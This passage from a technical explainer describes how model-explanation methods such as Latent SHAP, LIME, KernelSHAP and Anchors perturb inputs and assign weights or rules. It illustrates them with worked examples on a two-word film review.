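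With the original description, the formula returns the original input exactly, so the explanation starts from the model's real prediction. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021) points out that without the leftover part, *e*, a method based on gradients might evaluate the model on an off-distribution input. However, *e* never changes, so if the model relies on an unusual word that the topics don't capture, that word stays in every perturbed copy and gets no credit.

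For images, a neural network can learn the reverse map. De Mijolla and colleagues used pairs of networks in which an encoder describes a picture with a few numbers and a decoder turns those numbers back into a picture. Ideally, each number controls one property, such as position or size. To remove a property, the explainer replaces its number with the corresponding number from another picture, decodes the result, and queries the model.

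The first test of this approach used pictures of simple white shapes and a hand-coded classifier that counted the white pixels in the top half of each picture. The explanation correctly attributed the classifier's output to the shape's vertical position and size, and hardly at all to its outline, rotation or horizontal position. Superpixels couldn't have separated size from outline, because both affect the same pixels.

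The results were less clear in the second test, where the classifier detected whether a handwritten digit contains a closed loop. The explanation sensibly relied most on which digit it was. But the number that controlled stroke thickness also changed the size of the loop, so the explanation could attribute the effect of one property to the other. De Mijolla and colleagues conclude that an explanation can be no better than the representation it is based on.

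For photographs of faces, they used networks that edit a chosen attribute, such as hair colour. The model being explained predicted whether people had labelled a face "attractive", and the researchers wanted to know whether attributes such as gender or age influenced its predictions. Unlike highlighted pixels, an edited photograph can show this, provided that the editing network changes only the chosen attribute.

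### When there is only a forward map

Recognising a property is often much easier than creating it. A network that detects smiles is a forward map from photographs to the description "smiling", but it can't produce a photograph of the same person with a smile. *Latent SHAP* (Bitton, Malach and colleagues, 2022) adapts SHAP to cases like this, where only the forward map is available.

They overstate the case when they argue that LIME and SHAP need an invertible transformation to explain a model in readable features. LIME's age bands have no exact inverse, and sampling in the original space needs no reverse map at all. But ordinary SHAP has to query the model on particular combinations of features. It keeps some features of the input, takes the others from a *background dataset* of ordinary examples, and averages the model's outputs. With readable features, a combination can be a description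 such as "smiling, no hat, arched eyebrows" for which no photograph exists.

Latent SHAP estimates the missing outputs as follows:

1. Draw a background dataset and apply the forward map, so that each photograph also has a readable description.
2. For each set of readable features, combine those features of the photograph being explained with the remaining features of the background descriptions. These new descriptions have no model output.
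3. Combine the original inputs in the same way, pixel by pixel. The black-box model can read these combined images, and the forward map can describe them, which gives a reference list of descriptions with known outputs.
4. Measure how close each new description is to every description on the reference list.
5. Estimate each missing output as a weighted average of the known ones, with more weight for closer descriptions.
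6. Average the estimates for each set of readable features, and fit SHAP's linear surrogate to the results.

If the list held only three descriptions, with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and outputs 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, the estimate would be 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.71.

With a long reference list, the published formula for the weights would pull every estimate towards the overall average. The formula converts each distance *D* to a closeness score *m* = exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), which is between 0 and 1, and makes each weight proportional to exp(*m*). The closest description can therefore count at most *e* ≈ 2.7 times as much as the most distant one.

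Bitton and colleagues first tested Latent SHAP in a case with an exact inverse, so they could compare it with ordinary SHAP. They trained a simple classifier on eight numerical features and used principal component analysis, with all eight components, as the forward map. With 200 background examples, the mean cosine similarity between Latent SHAP's explanations and the exact ones was 0.93, where 1 means the same relative weights. Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the weights, so it wouldn't detect an explanation whose weights were all too small by the same factor.

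With a small amount of noise in the forward map and more than 100 background examples, the similarity was between 0.78 and 0.9. Computing SHAP values for the original features and translating them into components afterwards did very poorly. This is a limit of Pyreal's approach, because translation works when each readable feature has its own columns in the model, and each principal component can mix all eight features.

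The second test used CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities with 40 labelled attributes. As in de Mijolla and colleagues' study, the model predicted the "attractive" label. A second network served as the forward map by predicting the other 39 attributes. Its F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) was 82.7%, so the descriptions contained errors.

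There was no exact explanation to compare with this time, so the researchers judged the results by whether they made sense. Attributes such as heavy make-up had similar effects in the explanations and in the dataset's labels. That is weak evidence of fidelity, because the model may not rely on the same attributes as the people who labelled the photographs. The explanations also depended on the size of the background dataset. For one face, "high cheekbones" was the seventh most important attribute with 50 background examples but dropped out of the top nine with 150.

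Latent SHAP assumes a statistical link between the original inputs and their readable descriptions, so it uses the model's outputs for similar descriptions in place of the missing output. This can fail when the model uses something the descriptions leave out. Suppose smiling people in the photographs tend to have studio lighting, and the model responds only to the lighting. Latent SHAP could attribute the higher scores of photographs described as "smiling" to the smile. A network that changed the smile but not the lighting would show that the smile has no effect.

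## How does LIME make its perturbations and turn them into weights?

LIME chooses its surrogate model by solving an optimisation problem. Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of an input *x* as

*ξ*(*x*) = argmin<sub>*g* ∈ *G*</sub> [*L*(*f*, *g*, *π<sub>x</sub>*) + Ω(*g*)]

Here *G* is a family of readable models, such as linear models or decision trees, and argmin picks the member of *G* that minimizes the sum in brackets. The loss, *L*, measures how badly *g* imitates the black-box model *f* near *x*, and the proximity kernel, *π<sub>x</sub>*, defines what counts as near. The last term, Ω, measures how complex *g* is, for example by the depth of a tree. Without Ω, the *g* that best imitates a complicated model would usually be complicated too.

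Many methods would fit this formula. The one that people call LIME fills it in as follows:

- *G* contains only linear models, *g*(*z′*) = *w*<sub>0</sub> + *w*<sub>1</sub>*z′*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*z′*<sub>2</sub> + … The weight *w<sub>j</sub>* is the number the reader sees for component *j*, and *w*<sub>0</sub> is the surrogate's output when every component is absent.
- *L* is the sum of *π<sub>x</sub>*(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z′*))² over all perturbed inputs. Each *z* is the input that the reverse map builds from a mask *z′*, so the bracket contains the surrogate's error on that input.
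- Ω(*g*) is 0 if at most *K* weights differ from zero, and infinite otherwise. This is a hard limit on the length of the explanation.

The kernel is *π<sub>x</sub>*(*z*) = exp(−dist(*x*, *z*)² / *σ*²), where *σ* is its width. The original input has distance 0 and weight 1. An input at distance *σ* has weight 0.37, and one at distance 2*σ* has weight 0.02.

### From masks to weights

The algorithm has six steps:

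1. Draw a number at random to decide how many components to keep, then choose at random which ones. This gives a mask.
2. Use the reverse map to turn the mask into an input, and record the black-box model's output on it.
3. Compute the input's kernel weight from its distance to the original.
4. Repeat these steps until there are *N* perturbed inputs.
5. Select *K* components with the Lasso.
6. Fit the weights of those *K* components by weighted least squares.

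The two-stage draw in the first step matters because it produces more perturbed texts close to the original, and a local explanation depends on these. Suppose a text has 20 different words. If we tossed a coin for each word, almost every perturbed text would have about ten words left, and among 5,000 of them we would expect 0.1 texts that lack exactly one word. If we first draw the number of words to remove, with every number from 1 to 20 equally likely, we would expect 250 such texts.

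The fifth step uses the Lasso as a shortcut, because finding the best 10 components out of 100 by trying every combination would mean fitting more than 17 trillion models. The Lasso is a linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. A strong penalty forces every weight to zero. LIME gradually weakens the penalty, so that components enter the model one after another, and stops when *K* have entered. It then refits those components without the penalty, because the Lasso also shrinks the weights it keeps.

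### The review with two words

The review "This movie is not bad" has only four masks, so we can skip the sampling and fit the surrogate to all of them. The table shows the results when all four count equally and when they have kernel weights of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1.

| Text given to the model | Model's output | Surrogate, equal weights | Kernel weight | Surrogate, kernel weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
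| This movie is not bad | 0.90 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.83 |
| This movie is not | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| This movie is bad | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| This movie is | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.1 | −0.07 |
| **Weight of "not"** | | **0.30** | | **0.60** |
| **Weight of "bad"** | | **0.00** | | **0.30** |

If every perturbed sample counts equally, a word's weight is the mean output with the word minus the mean output without it. For "not" this is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. For "bad" it is 0.50 − 0.50 = 0.00, because the word raises the output by 0.5 in one context and lowers it by 0.5 in the other.

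A linear model can't represent the interaction between the two words, which is 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.6 = 1.0, so the surrogate's errors must add up to 1.0 in absolute value. Least squares makes the size of each error inversely proportional to its kernel weight. The errors are therefore in the ratio 1 : 2 : 2 : 10, which makes them 1/15, 2/15, 2/15 and 10/15 in size. Most of the error falls on the text furthest from the original, where the surrogate predicts a negative probability.

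As the weight of that last text approaches zero, the result approaches 0.80 for "not" and 0.50 for "bad". These are the drops in the output when we delete each word alone from the full review. With equal weights, LIME averages a word's effect over all contexts, while a narrow kernel moves the result towards the word's effect in this review. Both are useful, but a reader who sees only "bad: 0.30" can't tell which one it is. Neither shows that the effect of "bad" reverses when "not" is missing.

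If the words didn't interact, the surrogate would fit all four outputs exactly, and every kernel would give the same weights. The kernel therefore matters for words and superpixels only because they interact.

The limit *K* can also change the weights of the words LIME keeps. With the kernel weights above and *K* = 1, LIME keeps "not" and drops "bad", and the weight of "not" falls from 0.60 to 0.55 because it now includes part of the effect of "bad".

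### What the released library does

LIME's inventors also released a Python library, which most users run instead of the algorithm in the paper. The defaults below come mainly from the library's documentation. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes the text sampler, and *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the image sampler. An older copy of the tabular code is on Hugging Face.

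| | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | distinct words | superpixels found by the quickshift algorithm | quartile ranges and categories |
| How masks arise | draw how many words to remove, then which | keep each superpixel with probability 1/2 | draw a range or category for each column, by its frequency in the training data |
| Replacement content | none (deletion) | the superpixel's mean colour | a value from the range drawn |
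| Perturbed inputs | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Distance | cosine | cosine | Euclidean |
| Kernel width | 25 | 0.25 | 0.75 × √(number of columns) |
| Components reported | up to 10 | up to 100,000 | up to 10 |

The width of 25 for text is equivalent to the 0.25 for images, because the text code multiplies its distances by 100. The library also takes the square root of the paper's kernel, which gives exp(−dist² / (2 × width²)), so a width of 0.25 in the library corresponds to *σ* ≈ 0.35 in the paper's formula.

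By default, the library treats all occurrences of a word as one component and removes them together. If users choose to treat each position separately, it replaces a word with the placeholder "UNKWORDZ" instead of deleting it.

By default, if the user asks for six components or fewer, the library adds them one at a time, which is called forward selection. For more than six, it fits all the components and keeps those with the largest weights. The default number for text and tables is ten, so an ordinary run uses the second method. The library uses the Lasso only if the user selects it.

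The last step also differs. The library uses ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Garreau and Mardaoui ignore this penalty in their analysis because it is tiny compared with the loss on 1,000 images. The penalty shrinks the weights by roughly 1%.

LIME also needs training data for tables, but not for text or images. According to a tutorial for the library on nbviewer, the explainer needs the mean, standard deviation and quartiles of each numerical column, and the frequency of each value in each categorical column.

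### How local are the perturbations?

For text and images, the library measures distance between masks, so only the number of missing components matters. Deleting "not" from a review takes it no further from the original than deleting "this". If a share *t* of the components is missing, the cosine distance is 1 − √(1 − *t*). For tables, the Euclidean distance is the square root of the number of columns whose value has left its original range or category. With the default widths, this gives the following kernel weights:

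| Share of components changed | Text and images | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 25% | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 75% | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| 100% | 0.0003 | 0.41 |

A text with half its words removed gets half the weight of the original. For tables, the kernel does little to favour nearby rows. A row that shares no range or category with the person whose prediction is being explained still gets 41% of the maximum weight, however many columns there are.

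The samplers make the difference larger. The text sampler produces every number of deletions equally often, so some perturbed texts are close to the original and get more weight from the kernel. The image sampler keeps each superpixel with probability one half. For a photograph with 72 superpixels, like one that Garreau and Mardaoui use as an illustration, about 95% of the perturbed images keep between 28 and 44 of them. Those images have kernel weights between 0.32 and 0.68, and practically no perturbed image keeps 90% of the picture. The weight LIME assigns to a superpixel therefore describes how much it matters when about half of the photograph is missing. A narrower kernel wouldn't change this much, because practically none of the perturbed images are close to the original.

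For a table of numerical columns, the sampler draws each of the four quartile ranges about equally often, regardless of whose row is being explained. In a table with 12 such columns, a perturbed row falls in the same range as the original row in only three columns on average. The result is closer to comparing this person with the whole population than to studying small changes. The library has a setting that centres the draws on the original row, but in the copy on Hugging Face it works only if the user turns off the division into ranges.

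Turning it off raises another problem, because the distance then has to combine numbers and categories. SLDS LMU's *LIME and Neighborhood*, a textbook chapter, describes a measure that takes the Euclidean distance over the numerical columns and adds a multiple of the number of categorical columns that differ. Someone has to choose that multiple, and so decide, for example, how many years of age count as much as one change of occupation.

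### What the weights converge to

As the number of perturbed inputs grows, LIME's weights approach fixed values. Damien Garreau and several co-authors have derived formulas for these limits, so we can check LIME on models simple enough that we know the right answer. Their analyses leave out the selection of *K* components.

The formulas are easiest to read when the kernel is so wide that all perturbed inputs count equally. For images, Garreau and Mardaoui show that the weight of superpixel *j* is then

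*w<sub>j</sub>* = 2 × (mean output when *j* is present − mean output over all perturbed images)

For the review's four equally weighted masks, this gives 2 × (0.65 − 0.50) = 0.30 for "not" and 2 × (0.50 − 0.50) = 0 for "bad", as before.

The corresponding formula for text appears in Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, and builds on Mardaoui and Garreau's results. For a long text, the weight of word *j* is

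*w<sub>j</sub>* = 3 × (mean output when *j* is present − the average of that same mean over all words)

The second term is different because the text sampler doesn't draw words independently. A given word survives in about half of the perturbed texts. If another word has survived, the chance rises to about two thirds, because the sampler probably removed few words. Texts that contain *j* therefore tend to contain more of the other words too, and the formula has to subtract the effect of those extra words.

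Garreau and Mardaoui tested their formula on a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. When the shape spanned *p* superpixels, each received a weight of about 1/2<sup>*p*−1</sup>, both in theory and in five runs of LIME with 1,000 perturbed images each. For a model that needs *p* words to appear together, the text formula gives each word a weight of 6 / ((*p* + 1)(*p* + 2)).

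| Components needed together | Weight of each, images | Weight of each, long texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.05 |

LIME gives weight to the right components in every row, but the weights shrink as the prediction depends on more components together. For images, they soon become too small to distinguish from noise. An object can look unimportant because it covers ten patches and the prediction depends on all of them. A small weight is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't use something.

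Models that add up separate contributions don't have this problem. For a linear image model, if black replaces the missing patches, LIME's weight for a superpixel is the sum of each pixel's value times its coefficient. For a linear model of word frequencies, Mardaoui and Garreau find that a word's weight is approximately its coefficient multiplied by its frequency score in the text. They also show that LIME gives large weights to the words that decide the outcome of a simple decision tree.

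The limits are linear in the model as well, so the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations. A random forest averages the outputs of many trees, so its LIME weights are the average of the trees' LIME weights, apart from sampling noise.

Garreau and Mardaoui found that for image models whose output changes smoothly, LIME's weights resemble those of integrated gradients, even though LIME has no access to the model's internals. Integrated gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a blank image to the real one.

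Lopardo and colleagues applied the theory to a small neural network with one attention layer, which sets how much each word contributes to the network's internal summary of a text. In this network, a word can receive a lot of attention and still have no effect if the final layer cancels its contribution. LIME then correctly gives the word a weight near zero, whereas an attention-based explanation would still highlight it. On a review with 71 distinct words, the weights from five runs with default settings closely matched the predicted ones. This is good evidence for the formula on that network, but the proof covers only one layer and modern language models have many.

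The theory is much weaker on how many perturbed inputs LIME needs. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the weights are close to their limits with high probability once *N* exceeds a bound that grows with *d*<sup>9</sup> × exp(10/*ν*²), where *d* is the number of distinct words and *ν* is the kernel width. At the default width of 0.25, the exponential alone is about 10<sup>69</sup>. For images, the corresponding factor is about 10<sup>28</sup>. These bounds are sufficient but not necessary, and the experiments agreed with the theory after a few thousand queries. But users can't determine from the proofs whether 5,000 queries are enough.

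### When the kernel width cancels a weight

Changing the kernel width can reverse the sign of a weight. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted the weight of the word "came" in one text against the width, and it was negative at about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. Since the limit changes smoothly with the width, it must pass through zero somewhere in between, and at that width the word would seem not to matter in LIME's explanation.

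A small change to the running example produces the same effect. Suppose the model gives "This movie is" a score of 0.8 instead of 0.6. With equal weights, "bad" now gets a coefficient of −0.10, because it lowers the score by 0.7 without "not" and raises it by only 0.5 with "not". With the kernel weights from the table, its coefficient is +0.26. The two effects have opposite signs, and the kernel weights determine which one dominates.

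Garreau and von Luxburg studied the tabular version in 2020 and, according to Mardaoui and Garreau, also found that the kernel width can change a weight's sign and that some settings make a feature's weight zero. The formula for tables is simpler than the others because the sampler draws each column independently. A column's weight is the kernel-weighted mean output when its value stays in the original range, minus the same mean when it doesn't. If a model adds up a separate effect for each column, the width doesn't affect this difference, so changing the width can make a weight zero only where columns interact. The division into ranges can make a weight zero even without interactions.

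Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width, and they consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects. The documentation of ELI5, another Python package that implements LIME, also warns that neighbourhoods of different sizes can lead to opposite explanations. Repeating the fit with a few different widths is a practical precaution. It requires no new queries, because the same perturbed inputs and model outputs can be reused with new weights. If the sign of a component's coefficient depends on the width, the component's effect probably depends on what else is in the input, so a single number describes it poorly.

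### Why two runs can disagree

Knab and colleagues list instability as one of LIME's five main problems and attribute it partly to each run using its own random masks. Ribeiro and colleagues had argued that LIME is fairly robust to sampling noise because the kernel gives distant samples little weight. That argument is weak for images and tables, where the kernel gives all samples nearly equal weight. Weighting also discards information. By a standard measure of effective sample size, 5,000 texts with the default kernel weights carry about as much information as 3,300 equally weighted ones.

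For words and superpixels, the disagreement comes from the surrogate's errors. If a model's output is an exact sum of effects, any sufficiently varied sample gives the same weights. Otherwise, the weights depend on which errors happen to be in the sample. When each component is present half the time and all inputs count equally, the standard error of a weight is about 2*s*/√*N*, where *s* is the typical size of the surrogate's errors and *N* is the number of perturbed inputs. In the running example with inputs counted equally, every error has a size of 0.25, so the standard error is 0.05 with 100 perturbed inputs, 0.016 with 1,000 and 0.007 with 5,000.

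An uncertainty of 0.016 is harmless for a weight of 0.30, but it can easily reorder a list of small weights. Suppose two superpixels have true weights of 0.03 and 0.02, and the surrogate's errors are again about 0.25. With the default of 1,000 images, LIME would put them in the wrong order in about one run in three. Reducing that to one run in twenty would take about 13,500 images. Users often look only at the five superpixels with the largest positive weights, so the highlighted region can change from run to run.

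LIME has additional sources of randomness for images and tables. Unless the user supplies a seed, the image explainer picks a random one for the algorithm that divides the picture into superpixels, so the superpixels may differ between runs. For tables, LIME also draws a random value within each range.

A fixed seed makes every run identical, but it only hides the error. Running LIME several times with different seeds and reporting how much each weight varies is more informative. The tabular explainer also offers Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the draws evenly over each column's distribution. This replaces the draws from a normal distribution, which the copy on Hugging Face makes only when the division into ranges is off, so it may not help with the default settings.

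A more thorough remedy removes the steps that make LIME hard to control. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) analyse C-LIME, a variant for numerical data with no ranges, kernel or limit on the number of features. It draws perturbed inputs from a normal distribution centred on the original, with standard deviation *σ* in every column, and fits an ordinary linear model to them. As the sample grows, the weight of column *i* approaches the covariance between that column and the model's output, divided by *σ*². They prove that SmoothGrad, which averages the model's gradients over randomly shifted copies of the input, has the same limit.

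This limit also changes gradually from one input to the next. If the model's gradient is never larger than *M*, the explanations of two inputs differ by at most *M*/(2*σ*) times the distance between the inputs. With *M* = 1 and *σ* = 0.5, the explanations can't differ by more than the inputs do. Larger perturbations make the explanations steadier but less local. In experiments on synthetic and real data, C-LIME needed far fewer samples than the proven bound, and it converged faster when *σ* was small. However, it works only for numerical columns that people can already read, and the guarantee covers similar inputs, not repeated runs on the same input.

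### How KernelSHAP differs

KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's paper on SHAP, also draws masks, queries the model and fits a linear surrogate by weighted least squares. The main difference is the kernel. For a mask that keeps *k* out of *d′* components, KernelSHAP uses the weight

(*d′* − 1) / [*C*(*d′*, *k*) × *k* × (*d′* − *k*)]

where *C*(*d′*, *k*) is the number of masks of that size. The formula divides by zero for the full and the empty mask, so KernelSHAP requires the surrogate to match the model exactly on those two. With ten components, the two kernels compare as follows:

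| Components kept | LIME (text and image default) | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | exact match |
| 9 | 0.98 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.100 |
| 0 | 0.0003 | exact match |

LIME's kernel gives more weight to masks closer to the original. KernelSHAP's kernel gives the same weight to a mask with one component left as to a mask with one component missing, so it isn't local in LIME's sense. Lundberg and Lee chose these weights because they make the least-squares coefficients equal to the components' Shapley values.

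KernelSHAP has no kernel width to choose, and its weights always add up to the difference between the model's output on the full input and its output on the empty one. If a model needs five components together, KernelSHAP gives each 0.20, for a total of 1. As LIME's kernel widens, its total for the five approaches 0.71 for long texts and 0.31 for images.

For the film review, KernelSHAP starts from the output of 0.6 for "This movie is" and assigns 0.30 to "not" and 0.00 to "bad", which adds up to exactly 0.9, the model's output for the full review. With two components, LIME with equal weighting assigns the same word weights, but its surrogate gives the full review only 0.65. Although KernelSHAP matches the model's output, it still doesn't capture the interaction between "not" and "bad", and "bad" still gets zero.

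## How does Anchors make its perturbations and turn them into a rule?

Anchors searches for a rule rather than fitting a surrogate model, so it never has to divide the joint effect of "not" and "bad" between the two words. The rule, *A*, is a set of conditions joined by "and". Each condition is about one interpretable component of the original input, and might require that a word is present or that a person's age is in a certain range. *A*(*z*) equals 1 if the input *z* meets all the conditions, and 0 otherwise.

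### Precision and coverage

To test a rule, Anchors draws perturbed inputs that satisfy it. The notation *D*(*z*|*A*) stands for the perturbation distribution *D* restricted to those inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues define the rule's *precision* as

prec(*A*) = E<sub>*D*(*z*|*A*)</sub>[1<sub>*f*(*x*) = *f*(*z*)</sub>]

The term in brackets is 1 when the model gives *z* the same label as the original input *x*, and 0 when it doesn't. Precision is therefore the share of these perturbed inputs that keep the original label. The rule's *coverage* is the share of all inputs drawn from *D* that satisfy it:

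cov(*A*) = E<sub>*D*(*z*)</sub>[*A*(*z*)]

A rule is an anchor for *x* if *x* satisfies it and its precision is at least a threshold *τ*, which the paper sets to 0.95. When several rules qualify, Anchors prefers the one with the largest coverage.

For the review "This movie is not bad", suppose that *D* keeps "not" and "bad" independently, each with probability one half. The four possible texts are then equally likely. Suppose also that the model's label is "positive" when its output is above 0.5.

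| Rule | Perturbed texts that satisfy it | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conditions | all four | 0.5 | 1 |
| "not" is present | "This movie is not bad", "This movie is not" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "bad" is present | "This movie is not bad", "This movie is bad" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "not" and "bad" are present | "This movie is not bad" | 1 | 0.25 |

Only the last rule reaches 0.95, so it is the anchor. Its precision is trivially 1 here, because only the original text satisfies it. In a longer review, the words outside the rule would vary, and a precision of 1 would mean that none of those changes altered the label.

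With equal weighting, LIME gave "bad" a weight of zero, so a reader could conclude that the word is irrelevant. The anchor corrects that impression, but it doesn't reflect the model's confidence. If the output for "This movie is not" rose from 0.40 to 0.51, "not" alone would become the anchor, with a coverage of 0.5. The same increase would change each of LIME's weights by only about 0.06.

### A guarantee that holds only under *D*

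Anchors can't compute precision exactly for an arbitrary model, so it estimates precision from a sample and requires that

P(prec(*A*) ≥ *τ*) ≥ 1 − *δ*

With *τ* = 0.95 and *δ* = 0.05, up to one in twenty of the perturbed inputs that satisfy the rule may get a different label. There is also up to a 5% chance that the sample was misleading and the rule's true precision is below 0.95.

This guarantee says nothing about inputs that *D* doesn't produce. In the running example, changing only the probability of keeping each word gives three different anchors for the same model and the same review:

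| Chance of keeping each word | Precision with no conditions | Precision of "not" alone | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | "not" and "bad" |
| 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.96 | "not" (or "bad", equally good) |
| 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | no conditions |

In the last row, *D* changes the review so rarely that the label almost always stays the same, whatever the rule. A precision of 0.95 therefore doesn't mean the model labels 95% of real reviews containing those words as positive. In their 2016 workshop paper, Ribeiro and colleagues call *D* a "distribution of interest", so someone has to decide which inputs are of interest.

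### Searching for the rule

There are as many possible rules as masks, which is too many for Anchors to test. Instead, it starts with no conditions and adds one at a time. In each round, it makes candidate rules by adding each unused condition separately to the current rule, estimates their precision, and keeps the most promising.

Testing every candidate on the same number of samples would waste queries on clearly poor rules. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore treat the choice as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler chooses among several slot machines, or arms, with unknown payouts. Each candidate rule is an arm. To play it, Anchors draws a perturbed input that satisfies the rule and queries the model. The reward is 1 if the label stays the same and 0 otherwise, so the arm's average reward is the rule's precision.

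An existing algorithm called KL-LUCB decides which arms to play. To find the single best candidate, it works as follows:

1. Compute an estimate of each candidate's precision, with a lower and an upper confidence bound.
2. Pick the candidate with the highest estimate (the leader) and, among the others, the one with the highest upper bound (the rival).
3. Draw one more perturbed input for each of these two and update their bounds.
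4. Stop when the rival's upper bound is no more than *ε* above the leader's lower bound. Otherwise, return to step 2.

With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the leader's precision is then within *ε* of the best candidate's. Anchors still has to check whether the leader is an anchor. If *τ* lies between the lower and upper bounds on the leader's precision, Anchors keeps sampling until one of the bounds crosses *τ*.

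"KL" stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. For proportions near 1, bounds based on it are much tighter than the Hoeffding bounds in the workshop version. Suppose every sampled input keeps its label and we test one rule once, at 95% confidence. Establishing a precision of at least 0.95 then takes about 600 samples with a Hoeffding bound but only 59 with a KL bound. The search takes more samples than this because it tests many rules repeatedly.

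Rules just above the threshold take many samples to test, even with the tighter bounds. If 96% of the sampled inputs keep their label, the same single test takes about 2,700 samples. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest raising *ε* or *δ*, or capping the number of samples, when the search gets stuck on close comparisons.

Keeping only one rule per round also means that the search can't remove a condition it has added, and the best first condition may not belong to the best complete rule. The full version of Anchors therefore uses *beam search*, which keeps the *B* best candidates in each round and extends all of them. The paper uses *B* = 10, *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.05, and leaves studying the effect of these settings to future work. With *B* = 10 and a text of 20 different words, the third round considers at most 180 of the 1,140 possible three-word rules. The tolerance *ε* affects which candidates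 the search keeps in a round, but a rule still has to pass the test against *τ*.

In the running example, the beam keeps both one-word rules after the first round. The only candidate in the second round is the pair, which passes. Adding conditions never increases coverage, so once Anchors has found an anchor, it discards every candidate that covers less. It returns the anchor with the largest coverage of those it found.

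### Reusing earlier rules to save time

Ribeiro and colleagues reported that each explanation took between a few seconds and a few minutes. Explanations take longer when the model is slower to query, which is a particular problem with large language models. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026; first released in 2025) speeds up the search by storing unfinished rules and reusing them for similar inputs.

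For example, the anchor for the positive text "This is the best movie that I've ever seen" is "best", which doesn't occur in another positive text, "He was really nice today and helped me a lot". MAnchors replaces each component of the stored rule with the most similar one in the new input, so "best" becomes "nice". It then adds conditions in the usual way until the rule is precise enough. The stored rules are kept general, with a precision of only about 0.8, because general rules are easier to transfer. If no stored input is similar enough, MAnchors runs the ordinary search and stores a new rule.

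| Task and model | Anchors, average time | MAnchors, average time | Speed-up | Reduction in samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 513 s | 59 s | 8.74× | 87% |
| Sentiment, random forest | 32.1 s | 18.9 s | 1.69× | 32% |
| Images, YOLOv8 | 61.3 s | 31.9 s | 1.92× | 47% |
| Income, random forest | 8.51 s | 4.02 s | 2.11× | 54% |
| Income, neural network | 0.23 s | 0.12 s | 1.87× | 51% |
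| Income, boosted trees | 0.18 s | 0.10 s | 1.76× | 46% |

With a smaller language model, Gemma-2-2B, the speed-up was 4.56× for film reviews and 2.91× for news articles. The faster method produces slightly worse rules. For Llama 3, the average rule grew from 4.34 to 5.39 conditions and its coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. The method also needs many similar inputs to explain, so it helps little with explaining a single prediction.

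The timings from Yu and colleagues are hard to apply to other settings because they used *δ* = 0.6. They describe this as the default for Anchors, but the 2018 paper used 0.05. Under the definition in both papers, *δ* = 0.6 requires only 40% confidence that a rule reaches the threshold. A stricter setting needs more samples, and the speed-up could be larger or smaller.

### Perturbation distributions for text, tables and images

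Anchors uses the same search for every type of data, but its perturbation distribution depends on the type. The distributions in the 2018 paper also differ from those in the software that people use. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) examines the code that Ribeiro released for text data. The documentation of Alibi, an open-source explanation library, describes another implementation.

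| | 2018 paper | Alibi |
|---|---|---|
| Text | a similar word with the same part of speech | the placeholder "UNK", a similar word, or a word chosen by a language model |
| Tables | values from rows of a validation dataset | values from a training dataset |
| Images | patches of another picture | patches of another picture, or each superpixel's average value |

In the paper, Anchors perturbs text by replacing words outside the rule with random words of the same part of speech, favoring those with more similar embeddings. This produces coherent sentences of the same length as the original. The choice of replacements also affects which words the rule needs. If *D* replaced "bad" only with words like "awful" and "poor", the model might label nearly all the resulting sentences positive, and "not" alone would be the anchor.

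Lopardo and colleagues found that the released code uses a simpler method by default, replacing each word outside the rule with "UNK" independently with probability one half. A classifier that counts words from a fixed vocabulary treats this as deletion, but other classifiers may react to the odd sentences themselves. The code can also take replacement words from the language model BERT, but as of February 2023 it didn't include the method described in the Anchors paper.

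Alibi's language-model option can fill all the gaps at once, choosing each word independently, or fill them one at a time, which is slower but lets each new word fit the previous ones. To save time, a user can also have the model process only 10 masked sentences and draw 100 perturbed texts from its predictions, but those texts are less varied.

The released code also searches for the shortest rule instead of the one with the largest coverage. If *D* keeps each word with probability one half, the two goals are equivalent, because a rule with *k* words has a coverage of (1/2)<sup>*k*</sup>. They can differ if coverage is measured on real texts. Lopardo and colleagues give an anchor for a restaurant review consisting of "great", "not", "bad" and "fine". Its coverage is 0.12, because 12% of the reviews in the dataset contain all four words. If each word were kept with probability one half, its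 coverage would be about 0.06.

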